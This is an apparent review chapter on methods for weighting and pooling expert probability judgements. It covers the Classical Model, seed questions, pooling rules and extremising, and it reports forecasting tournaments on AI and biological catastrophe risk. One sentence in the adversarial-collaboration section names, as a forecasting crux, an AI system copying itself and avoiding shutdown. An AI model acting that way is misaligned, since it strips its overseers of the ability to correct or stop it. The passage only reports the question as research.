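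Another way to compare the combinations is to see which one's median is closer to the truth. According to Colson and Cooke, Eggstaff and colleagues found in 2014 that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million comparisons. These comparisons came from only 62 studies, because each study's seeds can be divided in thousands of ways, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would be.

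#### When one expert is much better

Performance weighting helps most when the panel includes a very well-calibrated expert. In the 49 studies, its score (accuracy multiplied by information) was typically 2.0 times that of equal weighting when one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times otherwise. Colson and Cooke found no correlation between this advantage and the number of experts or seed questions.

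One expert often receives all the weight. This happened in 15 of the 45 early panels, and clients sometimes asked how they could justify ignoring everyone else. Cooke and Goossens answer that the experts with no weight knew nothing that the others had not already contributed. That may be true of their numerical estimates, but an expert who gives poor ranges may still be the only one who has noticed that a landslide could block a dam's spillway. The analyst should therefore record every expert's reasons, whatever their weight.

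### Scrambling the panels

Experts' scores could differ only because some were tired or happened to know the answers to a few seed questions, in which case performance weights would mostly reflect luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each of the 49 panels.

Suppose 15 experts have each answered ten seed questions. A computer creates an imaginary expert by taking the answer to question 1 from a randomly chosen expert, the answer to question 2 from another random draw, and so on. It then creates a second from the answers that are left, and continues until it has used every answer once. The shuffled panel contains the same answers as the real one, but shuffling removes any consistent difference between experts. Cooke and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each panel and compared the shuffled panels' scores with the real ones.

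If one expert's ranges always miss and another's are well calibrated, their scores on ten questions might be 0 and 0.83, an average of about 0.4. Randomly shuffling the two experts' answers to each question gives each expert about half the misses, and both score close to zero. Consistent differences between experts therefore make a real panel's average accuracy higher than that of its shuffled versions.

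The real average was above the median of the shuffled averages in 42 of the 49 studies. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The panels' best scores, worst scores and spread also differed from the shuffled versions by more than chance could plausibly explain. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the differences between experts might be due entirely to chance in about a fifth of the panels.

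This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently across a set of seed questions. One plausible reason is that some experts habitually give ranges that are too narrow, and this habit would probably affect their answers to the target questions too.

Cooke and colleagues also argue that the result refutes the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That does not follow, because experts could differ consistently even if ten questions were too few to estimate the right weights. Similarly, in Dawes's comparison of formulas, equal weights sometimes beat weights fitted to a small sample, even though the cues were not equally useful. The cross-validation results are more relevant here because they test the weights themselves.

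### The dispute over equal weighting

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would do well on questions that were not used to set them. In 2008 he took 14 of the early Delft studies, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the combination on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies. If the methods were equally good, it would do better in at least 9 about 21% of the time.

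Lin and Cheng then applied the same approach to more of the Delft studies. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40.

Cooke's main objection to these tests is that removing one question at a time biases them against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says that the chance of heads is 80%, the other says 20%, and the coin comes up heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that came up tails, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, and the analyst tests this estimate on the removed toss, which came up tails. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a head. Over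 ten tosses, the procedure makes performance weighting look about 100 times worse than it is.

The bias is real, and removing two questions out of ten probably doesn't eliminate it, so the later tests that performance weighting won may still have been biased against it. But the coin example also supports the critics, because leaving out one toss gave one of two equally good experts four times as much influence as the other.

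Cooke also questions Lin and Cheng's figures. For a panel on sulphur trioxide, for example, they reported a combined score of 2.53, while the published figure was 0.547. For 6 of their 28 studies, he could not identify the Delft study they had used. He attributes some of the mismatches to old software and to different rules for handling missing answers, but he cannot explain most of them. These discrepancies are good reason to give Lin and Cheng's results less weight. The code that Colson and Cooke used also had errors, but they say they corrected them and checked the results against the standard software.

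Bolger and Rowe argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2015 that the evidence did not yet justify unequal weights. The journal published several replies, including one from Cooke, and Bolger and Rowe responded that only controlled experiments could settle the matter. Clients commissioned the Delft studies to answer their own questions, so the studies were not designed to compare ways of weighting experts.

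The ecological study by Hemming and colleagues is useful because they had worked on the IDEA procedure, which normally weights experts equally. They used 58 experts' answers to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find at a particular reef. Nobody could have looked up the answers, because all the questions concerned future surveys. The experts had volunteered and answered by email in eight groups. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weights can improve a group's judgements, but that this cannot be guaranteed beforehand. They see the main benefit of seed questions as showing whether equal or performance weights better represent the uncertainty.

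Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and nearly all of it concerns seed questions. The Delft data include a partial exception. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for 16 published indices of office rents in Dutch cities, which served as seeds, and for the rents of 15 properties that an investment firm managed. The firm's actual rents were known a year later. When Cooke and Goossens scored all 31 answers, the statistical accuracy was 0.82 for performance weighting and 0.005 for equal weighting. This is encouraging, but the 31 answers include the seeds, and all the questions were about rents in one country over a short period. The equally weighted medians for the seeds were also slightly closer to the truth than the performance-weighted ones, and the Classical Model does not take the accuracy of medians into account.

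The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. Cooke and Goossens say there is no scientific objection to equal weights if the combination has acceptable accuracy on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights when performance weights do better on the original seeds but worse in cross-validation. That rule is sensible on the present evidence. Performance weighting has the better record for panels with enough good seed questions, but its average advantage is modest and a client can't assume it will appear in a particular panel. Seed questions are useful either way, because without them nobody would notice that an equally weighted combination was badly calibrated.

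### Choosing seed questions

Performance weighting assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. This assumption does not hold when the seeds are general-knowledge questions. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which people's performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field.

In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best questions call for predictions on the same subject as the target questions. Suppose a panel must estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, and an official report on recent years is due next month. The analyst can ask the experts to predict the report's figures. The next best questions are about past but unpublished figures on the same subject, or call for predictions on a neighbouring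 subject. Questions about past figures on a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

Sometimes data exist only on a related subject. For a panel on how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently infected, the analysts wrote seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the recently infected species.

Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in the same format as the target questions, because skill at one type of judgement may not carry over to another. Seed questions should also require experts to reason under uncertainty, not just recall an answer. One or two specialists should check the questions, and they can't then serve on the panel.

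Seeds can be badly chosen, as in a study of space debris where experts had to estimate the amount of debris in orbit over the next ten years. For the seeds, they had to estimate how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They did not know the yearly figures, so they assumed a steady rise, but the real numbers went up and down almost at random. Cooke and Goossens accept that these seeds were a mistake because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

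Good scores on the seeds don't always mean useful knowledge either. In another study, traders estimated at each day's close where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next day. The best of them had a statistical accuracy of 0.95, but none predicted the opening better than a simple historical average. Their ranges were well calibrated because they knew how much prices usually moved overnight, but they didn't know which direction prices would move next.

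#### How many are enough

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has no more than 35 target questions. They base this on experience, since nobody has properly studied how the number of questions affects experts' fatigue.

Accuracy scores are coarse with ten seed questions. Nobody can match the expected shares exactly, because 5% of ten questions is half a question, so the highest possible score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts who give the same 5th and 95th percentiles but different medians on four questions, where the second expert's medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second 0.39, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between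 scores that are all well above 0.05.

Small changes in the seeds can also change the weights completely. In the study of office rents, there were eight seeds, out of 16, whose individual removal changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from one another. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different groups of 13 of those seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of these eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation therefore supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

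An analyst can check for this by removing each seed in turn and recalculating the answer to the target question. If the answer barely changes, it matters little which expert has the most weight. If it changes by a factor of ten, the client should see the whole spread of results.

Seed questions also cost money. Most of the 45 early studies took one to three months of someone's working time, though writing clear target questions would have taken much of that anyway.

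### Why rare events are harder to score

Analysts can learn much more about an expert's accuracy from ten ranges than from ten small probabilities. Each seed question tests the expert's percentiles, because the true value must fall into one of the expert's four intervals. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, they will miss about five answers on ten seed questions, while a well-calibrated expert would miss five or more only about once in 600 such tests. An analyst would learn very little from ten estimates of small accident risks, because ten cases without an accident, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, are compatible with very different risks.

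The version of the Classical Model that handles probabilities uses fixed bands, which are too coarse for rare events. According to Hanea and Nane, it also needs many more seed questions, and few people have used it.

Colson and Cooke object to using the Brier score instead, because adding up scores for separate events can hide an obvious error. If someone gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, the total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 100 times or 50 times. Comparing the stated probability with the overall frequency of heads would reveal the difference.

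The usual solution is to ask for a quantity related to the risk. The dam's owner could ask for a range for how many of 10,000 recorded gate tests ended in failure, then check it against the records. The number of cases has to be large, because percentiles can misrepresent an expert's beliefs when counts are close to zero. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose median is one diseased reef out of ten. The only lower number available for the 5th percentile is zero, which would imply a 5% chance of no diseased reefs, but the expert may think the chance is much higher.

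Analysts can also base seed questions on less extreme versions of the same event. In a Dutch study of dike failures, the target questions were about how far the true water level would differ from the predicted one when the water was more than 3.5 metres above normal. Such floods were too rare to check the experts' answers against, so the analysts used the same question about recorded floods of around 2 metres as a seed. The scores showed which experts understood the errors at 2 metres, and the analysts had to assume that the same experts would be the better judges at 3.5 metres.

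## Combining judgements when experts disagree or share evidence

In addition to a weight for each expert, the analyst needs a pooling rule, which is the formula that combines the experts' probabilities into one. For rare events, the choice of rule can change the combined probability severalfold, even if every expert has the same weight.

### Three rules applied to one example

Suppose three engineers put the chance that a dam will fail in the next ten years at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 7.0% and the median is 1%. Another rule uses odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root, because there are three experts:

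(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0136

The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists the arithmetic mean and the log-linear pool as the most widely used rules for combining judgements. For a yes-or-no event, the log-linear pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds.

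| Rule | Estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.001% | Highest estimate rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.29% | 1.9% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate and hardly changes when the lowest falls by a factor of 100. The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional changes at either end, so a single expert who answers zero makes the pooled probability zero. The median stays the same when the highest estimate rises or the lowest falls.

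The rules give much closer results when the event is neither rare nor nearly certain. Estimates of 20%, 40% and 70% have an arithmetic mean of 43%, a median of 40% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 42%.

### What the rules assume

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the engineers is right and the analyst has no idea which. Each engineer then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the probability of failure is a third of 0.1% plus a third of 1% plus a third of 20%, or 7.0%. If a failure would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $7.0 million. An owner who relied on the geometric mean of odds would expect to lose only $1.3 million. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean on these grounds.

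The essay also points out that averaged odds can be inconsistent when an event can happen in several ways. Suppose a flood or a landslide could destroy the dam, but not both. One engineer gives the flood a 1% chance and the landslide 0.01%, and another gives the reverse, so both put the total at 1.01%. If the analyst pools each cause separately and adds the results, the arithmetic mean still gives 1.01%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%.

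The arithmetic mean has a similar fault when multiple steps must all occur. If one engineer gives two steps probabilities of 10% and 1%, and another gives them 1% and 10%, both engineers put the combined probability at 0.1%. Multiplying the average probabilities for the two steps gives 0.3%. Analysts can avoid both problems by calculating each expert's overall probability before pooling.

The geometric mean of odds is suitable when all the experts are estimating the same risk and are as likely to overestimate it by a given factor as to underestimate it by that factor. If the risk is 0.1% and two engineers estimate it at 0.01% and 1%, each is wrong by a factor of ten. The geometric mean of their odds gives a risk of 0.1%, but the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 0.5%, five times too high. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts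 More Extreme*, explain that near 0% or 100% there is more room for error on one side, so random error pulls the arithmetic mean towards 50%.

Pooling odds also gives consistent answers when new evidence arrives. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that all three engineers consider four times as likely in a dam that will fail as in one that won't. Each engineer should then multiply their odds by four. Pooling with the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 5.2%, whether the analyst pools before or after this update. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 18% if the engineers update first and 23% if the analyst pools first.

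This discrepancy does not show that the arithmetic mean is wrong. If only one engineer is right, the crack is also evidence about which one, because it was more likely if the engineer who gave 20% is right. That engineer's weight should rise from 33% to 44%, and with the new weights the answer is 23% either way.

#### Does an extreme estimate reflect better evidence?

Pooling odds gives a very low estimate much more influence than averaging probabilities does, which makes sense if experts give extreme probabilities only when they have strong evidence. One reader, commenting on the essay, describes simulating experts who watch the same situation develop but stop at different times. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more, and averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than averaging the probabilities.

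The essay gives the counterexample of a coin tossed 20 times. Someone who knows nothing special about the coin will give any particular sequence a chance of about 1 in a million, so someone who gives one sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know something remarkable. Similarly, an expert may give a disaster a tiny probability only because such disasters are rare, while a colleague with a higher estimate may have noticed a warning sign.

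An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which expert to believe. Another reader imagines nine people who give a lottery ticket a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. Now suppose the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate odds of about 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the tenth person should get nearly all the weight, so the analyst has to ask outliers for their reasons.

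Readers of the essay also report that the median and the pooled odds scored better than the arithmetic mean on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. This is weak evidence about rare risks, because measures such as the Brier score barely distinguish between small probabilities.

### Averaging ranges and best guesses

Experts often estimate a quantity by giving percentiles, but averaging these can give a misleadingly narrow range when the experts disagree. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives a range of 5 to 6. Both experts consider those values very unlikely, and the range is as narrow as either expert's even though their disagreement should make the analyst less certain. Averaging their probability distributions instead, as the Classical Model does, gives a range from near 0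 to near 11.

Cooke (2022) explains the difference mathematically in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*. Averaging distributions gives a variance equal to the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as their means move apart. Averaging percentiles gives a variance no larger than the average of the experts' variances, however much they disagree. If the two experts' distributions are normal, averaging their percentiles gives a standard deviation of 0.3, while averaging their distributions gives 5.0.

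In the same 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues had studied, a test at the 5% level rejected the averaged percentiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 cases and the equally weighted distributions in two. Averaging percentiles is still reasonable for interpolation. If experts have estimated how widely a pollutant will spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, averaging the percentiles for those two distances gives a sensible range for 15 km.

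Averaging experts' best guesses can also produce large errors. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. Averaging their probability distributions instead gave a median close to 200.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that this is a general problem. The errors in experts' point forecasts seem to have very fat tails, so enormous errors occur often enough to dominate an average. His simulations show that averages of such values may never settle, because new extreme values keep moving them. Adding experts, or choosing a more diverse panel, then makes the average of their best guesses worse. If the experts give probability distributions instead, more experts and more diversity both improve the panel's statistical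 accuracy. Cooke concludes that analysts should combine distributions and not point estimates, whatever the weights.

*Wisdom or Madness*, an earlier conference paper (Cooke, 2025), reports on 40 panels that made 10,189 forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians produced percentage errors only slightly smaller than those of a randomly chosen expert. However, percentage errors make overestimates look much worse than underestimates. A forecast 100 times too high has an error of 9,900%, while one 100 times too low has an error of 99%. Some of the fat tail may therefore come from measuring errors as percentages.

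*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examines more than 169,000 estimates in 73 data sets and finds that large errors are more common than a normal distribution would imply. But most fitted curves have tails thin enough for averages to converge, so adding experts should still help. The paper suggests averaging the mean and the median.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so one extreme answer can move the mean of ten probabilities by at most 10 percentage points, but that is still a lot for a rare event. If nine experts say 1 in 10,000 and one says 10%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the majority's estimate.

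### Ten experts who have read the same report

Averaging can't remove an error that the experts share. If ten engineers rely on a report that overstates a dam's strength, all ten will underestimate the risk, and asking ten more engineers who rely on the same report won't help.

If n experts' errors each have a variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

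σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors of n experts each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the panel's average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts would have the same variance.

In Cooke's 40 panels, the average correlation between experts was 0.39, based on where the true values fell in their distributions. If their errors have the same correlation, ten experts provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A hundred experts are equivalent to about 2.5, and no panel, however large, can exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If the shared report causes 80% of the variance in the engineers' errors, ten of them provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent engineers.

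The correlation of 0.39 comes from questions about quantities with known answers. It may be higher for events that nobody has observed, because experts have fewer sources to draw on. If so, a new analysis based on different data could be more useful than asking many more experts who have read the old one. Agreement within a panel is not reassuring by itself, because Cooke found that it did not predict the panel's performance.

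### Extremising

If experts have independent evidence, the average of their probabilities can be too cautious. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible. Two experts each see a different toss, and both tosses are heads. Each expert correctly gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, and all three pooling rules combine these into 2/3. Somebody who had seen both tosses would say 3/4. If the experts had seen the same toss, 2/3 would have been right.

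Extremising is a correction that moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. Baron and colleagues use the formula

t = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the pooled probability and t is the extremised one. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so with a = 2.5 a forecast of 60% becomes 73%. Baron and colleagues suggest that forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they lack some of the relevant information, even though the group as a whole may have it.

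Extremising has worked well in forecasting tournaments. Baron and colleagues report that it improved the Brier scores of pooled forecasts about international events, even those pooled by the median. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a tournament team whose pooling algorithms became more extreme over the years and gave it "a critical advantage". *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared methods on 899 Metaculus questions and found that one extremising formula beat most alternatives.

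#### When experts share evidence

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that more extremising is appropriate when the experts' information overlaps less. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information can even make the average too extreme.

For example, two experts who initially consider every default rate equally plausible each examine two past loans. One finds two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default, while the other finds one default and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they examined four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the correct probability is 66.7%, so extremising would help. If they both examined one of the defaulted loans, they saw only three loans between them, two of which defaulted. The correct probability is then 60%, so extremising would make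 the average worse.

#### When the event is rare

Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that analysts who make a forecast more extreme should move it away from the base rate, the probability before the experts saw their evidence, rather than away from 50%. Moving it away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is further from the base rate than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

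This mistake can be very large for a rare event. Suppose 1 plant in 10,000 has a serious accident each year, and two inspectors with independent evidence each put the risk at a particular plant at 1 in 1,000. Each inspector's evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so the combined risk is about 1 in 100. Baron and colleagues' formula with a = 2.5 instead gives 1 in 32 million.

Analysts usually choose the value of a by testing different values on forecasts whose outcomes they know. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value was below 1, which moves forecasts towards 50%. A panel on rare events has no such record, so an analyst would have to use a value from other questions. This is hard to justify unless the experts' evidence overlaps about as much as the tournament forecasters' did and the event has a base rate near 50%.

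### Reporting the disagreement

Cooke's 2022 paper cites Morgan as arguing against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. One reason not to combine them is that a pooled figure hides resolvable disagreements.

If three engineers put a dam's chance of failure at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 7%, but the owner should respond differently than if all three had said 7%. Suppose a failure would cost $100 million and a $5 million repair would remove the risk. At 7%, the expected loss is $7 million, so the repair is worth making. But the engineer who says 20% may believe that the spillway gate and its backup share a power supply, which the owner can check. If a $200,000 inspection would reveal which engineer is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the owner could inspect first and repair only if the risk is 20%. This would reduce the expected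 cost from $5 million to about $2.2 million. If all three engineers said 7% for the same reasons, there would be no such disagreement to investigate.

The usual reply is that any decision implies some weighting of the experts. If the owner can't inspect the dam, skipping the repair makes financial sense only if the risk is below 5%. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is above 5%, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it. An owner who receives three estimates without a rule for combining them may choose the most convenient one.

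Analysts may also need a single figure for a larger calculation. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives the example of models that assess whether a treatment is worth its cost. These models have many other uncertain inputs, so running them separately for each expert can produce more scenarios than a decision-maker can use.

Analysts can report each expert's estimate and reasons alongside a pooled figure. They should choose the pooling rule before seeing the estimates, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can effectively decide whether the dam gets repaired. They should also report the results under other rules. Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. If the repair cost only $50,000, for example, it would be worth making even at the lowest estimate of 0.1%.

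## Whether accuracy on answerable questions carries over to unprecedented risks

When experts disagree as widely as the three dam engineers, it would help to know whose estimate to trust. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are even further apart, and nobody can test them with a seed question on the same event. Some researchers have therefore looked at how well people forecast nearer and smaller events. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

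1. Researchers can measure how accurately people answer questions that will soon be settled.
2. Accuracy is a lasting trait, so people who did well on those questions will tend to do well on others.
3. The trait also applies to remote catastrophes that have no precedent.
4. Estimates of such catastrophes should therefore give more weight to the people who did well.

Researchers can score short-range forecasts, but it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, especially if the answers all depend on the same trend. Some evidence suggests that accuracy lasts. Cooke's shuffled panels showed that experts differ consistently in accuracy across a set of questions, and forecasting tournaments have identified "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. There is least evidence that this accuracy carries over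 to remote catastrophes. On most subjects it helps to start from the frequency of similar events, but an unprecedented event has no such frequency, and forecasters who practise on elections get no feedback on how well they judge the risk of extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions. From June to October, 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, along with many shorter-range events. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons. The institute paid for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some forecasts ran to 2100, too far off for payment to depend on the outcome. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which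 rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median estimates of AI risk from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
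|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100. The two groups were closest on nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

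Four months of discussion barely changed participants' estimates. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

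Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said that replies often took more than a week, by which time the question had been forgotten. The same participant complained of hastily written notes and a large team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex topic. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better-organised discussion would also have failed.

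### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other would have.

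Experts were closer than superforecasters on AI progress but further off on climate technology. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

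Suppose an analyst gives the two groups equal weight, then treats the olympiad result as evidence about which group understands AI better. The experts had assigned that result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so the experts' weight would rise from 50% to 79%. The weighted average of the two medians for extinction by 2100 would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. That change is justified only if knowing how fast AI will improve helps someone judge whether it will cause human extinction.

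The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk, and found correlations close to zero. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore hardly change the combined estimate. The result can't show whether they judge long-range risk better than others do, because nobody knows the true risk. The measure of accuracy was also noisy, which would weaken any correlation. If only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear in the data as about 0.1, too small to detect with 169 people.

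### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked by video call for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

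Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion contributed little even to these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

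The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

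The two sides also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics' median estimate for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. These starting points are choices of comparison class, and forecasts for the next few years are unlikely to show which choice is right.

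### Forecasts of biological risk

An expert on a mechanism should at least know when a warning sign is near. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

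Most participants thought AI would not reach that standard until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model already met it in April 2025, when the institute and the research organisation SecureBio ran the test a few months after the survey. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports a separate comparison, in which o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

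The experts had misjudged the date by at least five years, but it doesn't follow that they had also underestimated the danger. A test of written answers is not a test of laboratory work. In Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters predicted the results of Active Site's trial, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. This time most of them expected too much of AI:

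| Median forecast of novices completing the tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. However, there were only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and all the questions concerned one trial of models from mid-2025.

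Comparing the two surveys also raises doubts about whether people revise their estimates as they say they will. Forecasters' answers in the first survey implied that the result on the virology test would raise their median estimate of the risk to about 1.5%. In the second survey, conducted after that result, forecasters again put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the forecasters were not all the same people and the second survey's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

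### The panel in 2026

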